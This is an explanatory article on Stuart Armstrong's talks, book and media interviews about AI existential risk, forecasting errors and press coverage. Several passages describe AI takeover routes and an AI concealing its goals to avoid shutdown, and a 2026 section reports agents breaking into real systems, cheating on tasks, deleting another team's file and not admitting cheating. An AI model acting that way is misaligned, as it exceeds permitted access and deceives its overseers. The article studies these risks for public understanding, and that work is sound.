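# Stuart Armstrong's public communication on AI risk: talks, interviews and media

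## Who is Stuart Armstrong, and what danger did he describe to the public?

Stuart Armstrong is a mathematician who studied the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Oxford in the 2010s and explained them to the public. He wrote a short book, *Smarter Than Us* (2014), gave conference talks, and answered questions from newspapers, technology sites and podcasters. His subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the kinds of intellectual work humans can. He argued that such a machine could wipe out humanity without hating people, because its designers had given it a goal that only sounded harmless.

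According to *Stuart Armstrong* (Danaylov, 2014), the page for a podcast interview, Armstrong was born in St Jerome, Quebec, in 1979 and took an Oxford doctorate in geometry. He then moved into computational biochemistry, where he designed quick ways for a computer to compare molecules and pick out possible medicines. By 2012 he was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research institute that ran from 2005 to April 2024. FHI worked on existential risks, the ones that would end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. Few others worked on these risks. In *Artificial Intelligence could kill us all* (2014), an interview with the technology news site The Next Web, Armstrong guessed that academics had published more papers on dung beetles, or on Star Trek, than on existential risk. He also compared his method to programming, since he tried to break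 every idea into terms so simple that a computer could use them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published his book, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. It did technical research on how to make advanced AI safe, and newcomers found its ideas hard to get into. On LessWrong, a forum popular with MIRI's supporters, one reader of the announcement *“Smarter than us” is out!* had been saying for years that MIRI needed introductory texts at four lengths, from 200 words to 200,000. The reader thought Armstrong's book was the 20,000-word one.

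### The book

MIRI commissioned the book and released it on 17 February 2014. It was offered as a download and through the Amazon and Apple stores (MIRI, *New eBook*, 2014), and a print edition followed later. Buyers of the download could choose their own price, including nothing, though the page suggested $2.99 (Armstrong, *Smarter Than Us*, 2014). The proceeds went to MIRI's research. The licence let anyone copy the text for non-commercial purposes. When a LessWrong reader asked whether the aim was free distribution or sales, the answer was "Mostly the former." Forum regulars who asked what was new in the book were told that it collected "the usual arguments" in an easy form, along with a short story about a battle between a Terminator and a true AI.

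In one sentence of the book, which readers copied out on Goodreads' *Smarter Than Us Quotes*, Armstrong outlines his argument that human-level AIs are plausible and could become extremely powerful. Programming them safely, he argues, means solving many problems in ethics and mathematics, and current expertise falls far short of what that requires.

The early chapters contrast strength with intelligence. Armstrong defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments, so his argument does not depend on whether a machine is conscious. The next chapters deal with power. He argues that an AI that was superhuman in any one of social ability, technological development or economic ability would quite likely come to dominate the world. He expects a machine that reached human level in one of these to soon surpass it.

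Later in the book, Armstrong writes that people are bad at programming because their brains evolved to understand other people, and a programmer is learning "to speak to an alien mind". Even the best software has about one error in every ten thousand lines. The designers of a safe AI would have to write human values into code despite these difficulties, and for that "it seems we need to solve nearly all of moral philosophy". Making the machine as moral as a person would not be enough, since no person has ever held so much power.

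Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, objected to that last demand in his review of the book for H+ Magazine. He found the book lucid but doubted that analytic philosophy, the careful defining and formalising of human values, was likely to save the world. Armstrong replied on LessWrong that he expected philosophy to split the problem into parts, solve some of them at least partly, show which holes remained, and bring out hidden assumptions in other people's proposals. That is a reasonable research programme, but it falls well short of solving nearly all of moral philosophy. If the book is right that safety requires that much, Armstrong was in effect admitting that nobody was close to achieving it.

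### Intelligence as a source of power

Armstrong (2014) compared humans with chimpanzees in *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*, an article for the academic news site The Conversation. A human brain is not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, yet humans number billions and have industry, while chimpanzees number a few hundred thousand and use simple wooden tools. Whether many other species survive now depends on what people choose to preserve. Armstrong asked whether a more intelligent machine would be to humans what humans are to the great apes.

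This is why he kept telling audiences to forget the Terminator, the killer robot of the films. He thought people feared this strong, hard-to-destroy robot because their ancestors had good reason to fear large predators. In the book he calls it "nothing but an armed and armored bear", a comparison he also used with journalists. He told The Next Web that he would be scared of a robot that could walk into a bar and leave with all the customers on its arms. A machine with that much social skill might also outdo people at politics, economics and perhaps technological research.

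A critic could say that humans owe their position to language, co-operation and many generations of stored knowledge, not to raw brainpower. Armstrong (2015) answered this objection in *Will Artificial Intelligence Destroy Humanity?*, an article for the website of the industrial company GE, by counting social capacity as a form of intelligence. The comparison then holds, but it applies only to machines that also have social capacity, and skill at calculation or chess is not enough.

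His second reason for expecting great power was that software copies easily. He told The Next Web that people could copy one AI of human-level intelligence a hundred times, train each copy in a different profession, and then copy each of those a hundred times. This would produce ten thousand highly skilled workers in a hundred professions, perhaps within a week, without any of the AIs being cleverer than a person. He expected the first effect to be near-total unemployment. Armstrong had noticed that talk of everybody losing their job held people's interest far more than talk of extinction, because it seemed more real to them. The Conversation article has a grander version of the copying argument, in which the copies form a committee with the talents of Edison, Plato, Einstein and Napoleon.

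This part of Armstrong's case is weak where it moves from what an AI could do to the conclusion that it would take control. He suggested that an AI could grow rich by predicting the stock market, make governments depend on its economic advice, manipulate people through personal assistants, or hack most of the world's computers. Each route is conceivable, but together they don't justify the book's shift from calling domination "quite likely" to saying "we can assume" it. The book also refers to domination by "AIs or AI-empowered humans", but domination by AI-empowered humans is a different danger, since the people in charge would have human motives.

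### Harmless goals with lethal solutions

Armstrong said that power alone does not make a machine dangerous, and the other half of his argument concerned goals. His usual example was an anti-virus program whose goal is to filter viruses out of incoming email with the highest possible success rate. If the program became superintelligent, it would notice that killing everyone and shutting down every computer solves its problem, because nobody would send any more email, and so no more viruses. He called this "sort of a silly example", but he thought that a world without humans would score well on a great many goals.

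Armstrong said that the obvious remedy, a rule against killing people, is much harder to write than it looks, because programmers would have to define "human being", "life" and "death" in code. Even if they succeeded, a machine told to keep every human alive would bury everyone ten kilometres down in concrete bunkers, on feeding drips, because any other course would leave a greater chance that somebody dies. Because its instructions don't mention freedom, company or daylight, the machine would sacrifice them for the smallest gain in safety.

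The Conversation article applied the same reasoning to happiness. An AI meant to raise people's scores on a happiness survey could publicly execute anyone who ticks "unhappy". If it measured happiness by a chemical marker in the brain, it could inject everyone with the chemical.

All these stories depend on a machine that pushes one measure as far as it can. A program that stopped at "good enough", or asked before doing anything drastic, would not build the bunkers. Armstrong's examples show how a small omission by the designers of such a machine could lead to disaster, but they do not show that every powerful AI would behave this way.

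A more common complaint is that the examples assume a stupid machine, since anything clever enough to kill everybody would surely know that its makers had not meant that. Armstrong gave two answers in The Conversation. The first was that the AI might not understand what its makers meant. A person told to "filter out the spam" takes the order to include "and don't kill everyone in the world", but an alien mind may not. (He made an exception for whole-brain emulation, a detailed copy of a human brain run on a computer. It would know what "keep humans safe" means, and the worry would be the familiar one about a very powerful human.) His second answer was that the AI might know what the programmers wanted and have no reason to care, because "Its motivation is its programming, not what the programming should have been." It would even have a reason to hide this while it was weak, since it could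 not reach its goal if it were switched off.

The evidence of 2026 favours the second answer. Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away signs that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly, but it found no goal beyond the task and no attempt to escape oversight. Agents also cheat on a smaller scale in office-style work. In tests published in the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, agents cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8 percent of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent with Gemini 4 Hydrogen.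 Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was told to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a file another team was using. Today's models seldom fail by misreading words. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, told 22 models to solve security puzzles without cheating, and even under the sternest wording, eight passed some puzzles by cheating. The evidence on concealment is mixed. Anthropic saw none in its four cases, but when the UK's AI Security Institute caught five models cheating, most would not admit it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The differences between models also count against Armstrong's bleaker claim. If one agent cheats in fewer than one run in a hundred, developers can evidently give a machine some motive to respect the spirit of an order,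 at least on tasks of this size.

### A chance that he could not put below 1 percent

Armstrong ranked AI above better-known catastrophes because of what would happen to the survivors. He told The Next Web that a nuclear war would kill a fairly small share of humanity directly. Fallout would add to the toll, and with a nuclear winter and extreme assumptions it might reach 90, 95 or even 99 percent. Killing everyone would be very hard, and the same is true of a pandemic. If an AI went bad and killed 95 percent, however, "the remaining 5% would be extinguished soon after". He did not explain why, but it follows from the rest of his argument that an intelligent agent whose plan required a world without people would, unlike fallout, look for survivors.

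He spoke more loosely in a short newspaper interview with Metro US, *Will the rise of artificial intelligence mean the end of civilization?*, where he said that nuclear war, epidemics and supervolcanoes could "really easily" kill 95 percent of the population. That is hard to reconcile with the stretching he described to The Next Web, though the contrast he was drawing holds either way.

The Metro interviewer asked whether this was just scaremongering. Armstrong said he was not claiming that disaster was imminent. He said a 10 percent or a 1 percent chance of disaster would justify the work, and added, "I can't say it's below 1 percent."

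He did not turn the figure into deaths in that interview. About 7.2 billion people were alive in 2014, so a 1 percent chance that everyone dies and a 99 percent chance that nobody does averages out to 72 million deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. At 10 percent, the average would be 720 million. Neither number includes the people who would never be born, who are a large part of the loss for anyone who worries about existential risk.

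The 1 percent figure is a problem because nobody had measured it, and nobody could without an AGI to observe. If a person may give any imaginable disaster a small probability and then multiply by the population of the Earth, many imaginable disasters will look urgent. The multiplication also requires an estimate of the risk, and Armstrong didn't give one when he said "I can't say it's below 1 percent." He meant that he could not rule out a risk that high, but the true risk could still be far smaller.

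Armstrong replied, speaking of climate change and AI together, that people hear scientists are unsure and conclude that they are safe, when more uncertainty nearly always means a greater chance of very bad outcomes too. Not knowing about AI, he said, "is not at all the same thing" as knowing that it is safe. This is a good answer to complacency, and 1 percent is not so small that the reasoning becomes absurd, since people insure their houses against less likely losses. But the reply gives no basis for the 1 percent estimate, which could be too high or too low, so the figure of 72 million is best read as an illustration of what is at stake if he was right.

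### The burden of proof

In a talk at the Singularity Summit, *How We’re Predicting AI* (Armstrong, 2012), Armstrong had used an argument that relied less on the number. He discussed a thesis that he named after the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its strong form says that dangerous behaviour is generic among highly intelligent AGIs. Armstrong called that "a massive oversimplification" and proposed a more defensible version, which says that many AGI designs have the potential for unexpected dangerous behaviour, and that AGI programmers should therefore show moderate sceptics that their design is safe.

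Armstrong thought the programmers should be able to persuade moderate sceptics, meaning people other than their teammates or their mother, though not necessarily Omohundro and Yudkowsky. Anyone who thought the thesis was wrong could easily prove it by persuading such sceptics. If the programmers could not do that in the face of strong arguments for danger, he asked them, "why are you going ahead?"

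In the GE article of October 2015, Armstrong put numbers on the same demand. Nobody had built an AI of this kind or had a theory of how to, and the experts who made forecasts had been badly overconfident. He concluded that it would be absurd to put the probability that AI endangers humanity above 90 percent or below 10 percent. He considered a 10 percent chance of a deadly threat ample reason to act. In his view, to prove him wrong, doubters would first have to settle on a level of risk low enough to ignore and then show that AI fell below it.

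He suggested 0.001 percent as an example of such a level and said that it came to 700,000 expected deaths. That is ten times too high, since 0.001 percent of 7 billion is 70,000. The mistake makes little difference to the argument, because a technology with 70,000 expected deaths would still need a serious defence. His more relevant claim was that people who say they have one chance in a thousand of being wrong turn out to be wrong about 15 percent of the time. So a confident statement that the risk is tiny should not reassure anybody unless strong evidence supports it.

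The bounds of 10 and 90 percent are no more based on measurement than the 1 percent in the Metro interview was, and Armstrong mentioned no new evidence for raising the lower bound tenfold. The demand for a demonstration of safety doesn't depend on either figure. It requires only very large stakes and a believable way for things to go wrong, and it places the burden of proof on the people who want to build the machine. Most societies treat new drugs and aircraft in much the same way. But the demand is harder to meet for AGI, because a drug company can run a trial, while an AGI programmer would have to satisfy sceptics about a machine that does not exist yet. Armstrong did not say how much evidence a moderate sceptic should accept. Waiting also has a downside, which grows with the good that a safe AI could do.

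In a May 2014 interview with Danaylov, Armstrong said that if existential risks did not get us first, "the future is probably going to be wonderful". According to the abstract of his TEDx talk, *Existential risks and extreme opportunities*, AI is the least understood of the great risks and potentially the deadliest. The abstract describes the problem as very hard, both as philosophy and as programming, but with a world of "dramatic abundance of health, wealth, and happiness" to expect if people solve it. Armstrong told The Next Web that he did not really know how to organise such a society, except that people would need something worthwhile to do. He could imagine philosophers still doing philosophy, even with machines that did it better, and perhaps some traditional farmers.

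## What did he tell audiences about when AI would arrive?

Armstrong told audiences that neither he nor anyone else knew when AGI would arrive, and that experts who named a year were usually far too confident. He argued this most fully in his talk at the 2012 Singularity Summit. The annual conference on the future of technology regularly drew more than 800 people, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. The other speakers that year included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had long predicted that a computer would pass for a human in conversation by 2029.

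Armstrong opened with two failed predictions. In his telling, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, expected a few months' work to produce AGI or something close to it. Nine years later, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that AI had nearly reached its limit. Armstrong then showed the audience a forecast that AGI was 15 to 25 years away and asked them to guess who had made it. He said various people had made it that year, and others had made it in 2011, 2010 and earlier, going back much more than 25 years.

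The Dartmouth example was a little unfair. The organisers' proposal promised only "a significant advance" on one or more problems, such as getting machines to use language, if ten people worked for a summer. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) quote the proposal in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* and treat it more kindly. The organisers had built computers and programming languages, and had sensibly divided their problem into parts. Dreyfus had no background in AI. People at the time should have trusted the organisers over Dreyfus, but he turned out to be much closer to the truth.

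### Why he expected the forecasts to be poor

Armstrong began by explaining why AGI forecasters depend on expert judgement. Physicists can deduce and experiment. Historians have only past examples to go on, and AGI forecasters lack even those because nobody has ever built an AGI.

He then turned to the psychologist James Shanteau, who had studied which kinds of task experts do well. Armstrong thought three of Shanteau's conditions mattered most. The most important was feedback, because people improve when they quickly learn whether they were right, and an AGI forecaster may wait a whole career without finding out. Another was agreement. If experts with similar training reach opposite conclusions, an outsider cannot use their insight without an objective way to choose between them. His slide showed the economist Paul Krugman and a Chicago economist insulting each other's work. The third was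 whether experts can break the problem into parts and estimate each one. Forecasters could do this for AGI, but Armstrong found that surprisingly few did, and he said too many just felt that AGI could not take longer than 30 years.

Armstrong told the audience, "Your guess is probably as good as an expert's, which is bad." He advised spreading the probability over many more years. Someone who is certain that AI will arrive in 2040 claims to know better than everyone who gave another date, and would need extraordinary evidence for that, whereas someone who says "roughly 2040, give or take a few decades" contradicts far fewer people.

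### Grind and insight

Armstrong's colleagues at FHI distinguished between predicting "grind" and predicting "insight". Grind is work that will get done if enough people keep at it for long enough. Armstrong's example was the next Michael Bay blockbuster, which needs a producer, actors, artists and marketers. Earlier films show roughly how long such a production takes and how far it overruns. Insight needs a new idea. As an example, Armstrong asked whether anyone could say when somebody would solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

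Armstrong complained that many AGI forecasters were predicting insight while pretending to predict grind. The most common example was an argument he called "Moore's law, hence AGI". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Forecasters used it to find the year in which a computer would match the brain in operations per second, or in some count of connections, and announced AGI for that year. Building such a computer is a matter of grind and fairly predictable, but the forecasters hadn't explained how to make it intelligent, which is the hard part. When a questioner suggested that economic demand might matter more than technology, Armstrong replied that people already wanted to build AGI but lacked the necessary insights.

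Armstrong thought more highly of philosophers' claims, provided that someone narrowed them first. "Gödel's theorem proves AGI is impossible" provokes a heated argument, but programmers can check a weaker version, that an AGI may have trouble reasoning about itself. Dreyfus's claim that computers cannot cope with ambiguity became true once Armstrong added "using 1965 AI approaches". He used the same method to arrive at his demand that programmers show sceptics their design is safe.

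### Ninety-five predictions

The figures in the talk came from a study with Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers there, had collected 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, and 95 of them gave a timeline for human-level AI. Few were in a convenient form, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using rules described in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). For a range, he took the midpoint. If the predictor gave a year with a 50 percent chance, he took that year, and for a survey he took the median expert's answer. If someone had predicted a date only for a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged.

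This required a lot of judgement, as he admitted, and it could mislead. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, gives an example in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. People who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but the midpoint rule can put their predictions 50 years apart.

Expert predictions of when AI would arrive commonly differed by fifty years and showed no sign of converging. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular explanations for bad forecasts. One, the Maes-Garreau law, holds that people predict AGI just before their own deaths, in time for it to save them. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 (22 percent) fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait (r = −0.017),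 whereas the law implies that older people should predict shorter waits.

The other explanation, that forecasters always place AGI 15 to 25 years away, fit the predictions better. That is near enough for AGI to be worth working on but too far off for the forecasters to be proved wrong soon. About a third of the predictions fell in that range, including 21 of the 62 classed as expert in the study and 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a hint that newer forecasters were repeating old mistakes.

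That last comparison is weaker than it looks. As AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out, it compared failed predictions with all predictions, rather than old ones with new ones. A 1970 prediction that AGI would arrive in 2050 has not failed yet, so the failed group leaves out the predictions with the longest waits. But when AI Impacts compared predictions from before and after 2000, the waits were fairly similar.

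### The 2016 correction

The study's most quotable claim, that experts and non-experts made the same predictions, was wrong, or at least untested. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column identifying experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced the claim to a column that recorded how each person had reached a prediction. One entry was "expert authority", which seems to have meant that an expert had relied on intuition, or that a non-expert had relied on experts. That label appeared on 62 predictions, the same number as the supposed experts.

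So the study had compared two groups that each mixed experts and non-experts. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter counted as non-experts, while the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. Kurzweil and four others were in both groups because they had made several predictions and had not always given reasons. Sotala confirmed the mistake, and Armstrong supplied a new analysis that sorted the predictors by occupation. The table shows his percentages beside the median dates from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

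| Predictors | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Share 10–25 years ahead | Share over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups are tiny (only six futurists and six in "everyone else" since 2000), but they differ. Armstrong still saw a clear preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "everyone else", but he had widened the window from ten years to fifteen, and only about a quarter of the ordinary AI researchers fell inside it. AGI researchers and futurists most often said "about twenty years". One likely reason, which AI Impacts suggests, is that optimists about a technology choose to work on it.

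In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Sotala rightly argued that the broader conclusion stood, because experts still disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and the psychology of expertise gave reasons to expect poor forecasts. The finding against the Maes-Garreau law also stands, since it never used the faulty column, as does the finding that a third of all predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away. A difference between experts and non-experts does not show that either group is accurate. But Armstrong had lost his evidence that expertise adds nothing, which he had been using in public. He and his co-authors repeated the claim in their 2014 paper, and in March 2014 he told The Next Web there was "no reason to suspect that these experts know what they're talking about". AI Impacts takes a milder view, that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but may still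 be fairly informative.

### His own dates

After the talk, a man in the audience asked whether more uncertainty just meant a later date. Armstrong said it could also mean an earlier one, since a crucial insight might arrive tomorrow. His own 80 percent estimate, which he had not fully worked out, was "something like 5 to 100 years". The audience laughed. That range runs from 2017 to 2112 and leaves a 20 percent chance that AI arrives earlier, later or never.

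He did not say which part of the range he thought most likely, so any single date for his prediction depends on how the range is read. The midpoint rule from his own study would give 2064. If he was thinking in ratios, with AGI as likely to take more than 22 years as less, the middle would be about 2035, close to the common prediction of "about twenty years".

In 2014 he gave journalists much the same answer. He told The Next Web that AGI might not come for centuries, but that anyone who could imagine it in a century should also be able to imagine it in five years. He said somebody might find a fairly neat algorithm, feed it a lot of data and discover that it generalised well. He thought this was unlikely to happen soon but would not rule it out.

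Armstrong was more willing to give dates for whole-brain emulation, which would involve slicing up a brain, scanning the slices and building a model from the scans. He considered these forecasts the best available because the forecasters had divided the job into stages, stated their assumptions and given reasons to think it required sustained work rather than new insights. The work would also provide some feedback along the way, and there was more than one way to do it. His colleague Anders Sandberg had run a computer model many times with varied assumptions, under three scenarios, and got dates across the whole century. Armstrong told Metro US that emulation, if possible, should be available from 2070, with predictions ranging from 2040 to 2110.

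In the talk, Armstrong used the 70-year range of emulation dates as a warning, saying that if the best forecast was uncertain by about a century, other forecasts should be at least as uncertain. That doesn't quite follow, because the range reflects how hard it is to scan and copy a brain, and somebody could build an AGI without doing either.

### The dates against 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Armstrong had used the problem 14 years earlier as an example of an insight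 nobody could date. He and Sotala had guessed from its age that it probably wasn't about to be solved.

Later forecasters did no better. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd, writing before the Riemann proof, reports that AI already seemed to have solved another of the seven Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. The median estimate was about 28 years too late, which supports Armstrong's view that insight is hard to date. But the Riemann proof counts against his sharp distinction between grind and insight. If a company can run a machine that finds new mathematical ideas, then money and computing power can produce some of the insight. The "Moore's law, hence AGI" forecasters had not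 justified their leap, but more computing has mattered more than Armstrong's criticism implied. His outside chance, an algorithm fed a lot of data, is a fair description of how today's language models began.

Forecasts of AGI now range from next year to mid-century. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The Institute for Security and Technology asked national security professionals for their forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues give the earliest dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), which forecasts when an AI would make a company's human researchers unnecessary.

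| Forecasters | When asked | Middle estimate | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | 2050 | 24 |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | 2047 | 21 |
| Security professionals (Institute for Security and Technology) | 2026 | 2032 | 6 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 2027 (AI researcher only) | 1 |

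These groups answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute counted a system as AGI only if it could beat nine out of ten professionals in every desk occupation at no more than five times the cost. Its dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Even so, the large panels of AI specialists still put AI's arrival 15 to 25 years away, as Armstrong's predictors did, while the last two groups' forecasts now fall outside that range. Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

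Experts now get some of the feedback that Armstrong worried they lacked, but only on smaller milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that they still have no track record on AGI and that their answers change with the wording of the question. When Todd scored 18 months of forecasts on smaller milestones, the AI experts had underestimated progress, but the superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it more. In August 2025 Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. The score had reached 94 percent by September. On questions like these an expert's guess is better than a layman's, contrary to what Armstrong told his audience.

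His advice to widen uncertainty in both directions has held up much better. Many people take "uncertain" to mean "later", and anyone who widened their range only in that direction would have done badly in the past two years. Lifland and colleagues forecast AI progress with a detailed model, yet in August 2026 even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance to the speed-up they inferred three months later. Armstrong deserves only modest credit for his own range, which ran from 2017 to 2112. The absence of AGI so far is consistent with it, but a range that long is very hard to prove wrong and of little help to anyone with a decision to make this decade.

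Armstrong's greater trust in brain emulation dates is harder to defend. The dates have not been proved wrong, since the earliest was 2040, but nobody has emulated a human brain, and the remaining work is enormous. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and emulating one would take more than a wiring map. Meanwhile, AI systems that do not copy any particular brain went from novelties to proving theorems. Armstrong was right that the emulation forecasters had explained their reasoning better. But their clear list of steps gave them little idea of how quickly anyone would complete them, or whether a different technology would produce human-level AI first.

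## How did the press report him, and what did the book contribute?

Reporters who interviewed Armstrong in 2014 and 2015 generally printed what he had said, including his doubts about dates. Headline writers and outlets that rewrote other outlets' stories were less careful, and often presented a risk as a prediction. His book supplied some of the images in this coverage, but news stories rarely mentioned it. The news agency AFP did quote it by title in December 2014, but placed the passage among the arguments against worrying.

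### The DeepMind interview

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a young British AI company. Press reports of the price ranged from £242 million to £400 million. Armstrong discussed the purchase with Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, on *Today*, BBC Radio 4's morning news programme, according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor on BBC Radio*. Armstrong welcomed Google's plan for an ethics board, then listed some short-term risks. He said everyone knew about autonomous drones, but a program that recognises pictures of cats can also recognise human faces, which makes mass surveillance possible. He also said many professions could face mass unemployment.

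The Future of Humanity Institute's notice about the interview put Armstrong's praise for the ethics board before his worries. A press report on the website of the Oxford Martin School, the research centre to which the institute belonged, opened with mass unemployment and called his remarks a "stark warning". The two accounts give much the same facts, but their first sentences give very different impressions of what he thought of the deal.

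The press report also made the two guests sound more united than they were. It said that Shanahan "backed up" Armstrong's concerns. Shanahan agreed that the short-term issues needed discussion, but he pointed out that earlier technologies had often created jobs while destroying others. Armstrong worried that computers could take over jobs faster than new ones appeared. The report left out the main question about employment, which was whether AI would differ from earlier technologies in this way.

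Armstrong named logistics, administration and insurance underwriting as especially vulnerable, and mentioned "some studies". He was probably thinking of a 2013 paper by two Oxford colleagues, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Insurance underwriters and freight agents were near the top of their list. On the radio he gave no date and no number of jobs, so later employment figures could hardly prove him wrong.

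### An interview and its copy

The Next Web published its interview with Armstrong on 8 March 2014, under a headline about AI killing us all and with pictures of HAL 9000 and a life-size Terminator. The text was much more careful than the headline and pictures. It gave Armstrong room for long answers and kept his qualifications, including that AGI might be centuries away, that he thought his own anti-virus example was silly, and that uncertainty was no reason to feel safe. At the end, though, the writer returned to the Terminator, which Armstrong had asked everyone to forget, and warned readers to be ready "when the machines rise".

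Armstrong also said it was hard to get a hearing, mostly because people didn't believe him. He said that people, including decision makers, grouped extinction with "apocalypses and religions or crazy people", whereas losing a job was a "perfectly respectable" fear. He found that audiences therefore paid more attention when he talked about unemployment. The *Today* report's editors seem to have also thought unemployment would get more attention, but The Next Web's editors put extinction in the headline.

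HuffPost UK then retold the interview in *Artificial Intelligence Poses 'Extinction Risk' To Humanity Says Oxford University's Stuart Armstrong* and referred readers to The Next Web for the rest. A second headline read "Super-Intelligent Computers Could Enslave Humanity Says Oxford University. (Or They'll Just Kill Us.)" Armstrong had said nothing about slavery in the interview, and he was speaking for himself, not the university. The article also called him a professor, though he was a research fellow.

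HuffPost UK made a smaller cut that did more damage to Armstrong's argument. It quoted his example of an anti-virus program that kills everyone to stop infected email, but left out the next sentence, in which he called the example silly and explained its point. The article introduced the example as a case of "widespread anti-human violence", although the program Armstrong described isn't hostile to people. Without his explanation, the example sounds like a forecast about murderous software.

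HuffPost UK told readers near the top of its article that almost everything about AI was uncertain. But it was more reassuring than Armstrong when it added that "we're nowhere near it". He had said that AGI probably wasn't coming soon, but also that the arguments against its coming soon were "quite weak". The article ended by crediting him with a plan to adjust society, especially employment, before AI changed it. He had told The Next Web only that job losses were worth worrying about.

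The Future of Humanity Institute's *Daniel Dewey interviewed on existential risk*, a page of news items, has a fair one-sentence summary of an interview Armstrong gave that spring. According to the summary, predictions and consequences remained uncertain, and the subject needed more research.

The word "enslave" probably came from fiction. *Life, but not as we know it* (Goode, 2018) traces the robot uprising back to Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, which took the word "robot" from a Slavonic word for forced labour. Goode argues that science fiction has taught people to expect technology either to serve them or to enslave them. The danger Armstrong describes fits neither expectation, because his machines kill or imprison people while carrying out human orders.

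### Films and the Singularity

Metro US interviewed Armstrong ahead of the release of *Transcendence*, in which a scientist uploads his mind to a computer, and also asked him about *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system. He called *Transcendence* a more realistic picture of the danger than the Terminator, because it dealt with whole-brain emulation. He thought *Her* understated the effects of such a machine, which he said would transform the economy and politics, "and not just the love affairs of one particular guy".

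The question-and-answer format helped him because his statement that the sky was not about to fall appeared in the same answer as his figures of 1 and 10 percent. The introduction was blunter, calling superior intelligence "the greatest threat", ahead of nuclear war and natural disasters. In his answers, Armstrong said only that AI was one of the few disasters that could kill everybody.

In October he spoke to the Irish magazine Totally Dublin for *Entry Level* (2014), an introductory article on the "Singularity", a supposed moment, often dated to about 2045, when machines overtake human minds. Armstrong explained that FHI preferred the term "intelligence explosion" because "Singularity" had near-religious connotations. He also said that nobody could give a timeline for such an event, though one could describe what it might be like. The magazine printed these points but still put "The Singularity"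 in the article's title and the 2045 date in its opening. It got his main idea right, quoting his phrase "lethal indifference" to describe the danger, which he said was not an evil AI.

### AFP's use of the book

On 2 December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". AFP asked other experts whether they agreed, and Ingham and Mollard (2014) reported in *Artificial intelligence* that they were divided. Among the sceptical views, the article named and quoted *Smarter Than Us*. In the quoted passage, from a discussion of failed forecasts, Armstrong wrote that predictions of AI in 15 to 25 years had "littered the field" since 1956 and that, "unless we missed something really spectacular in the news recently", none had come true.

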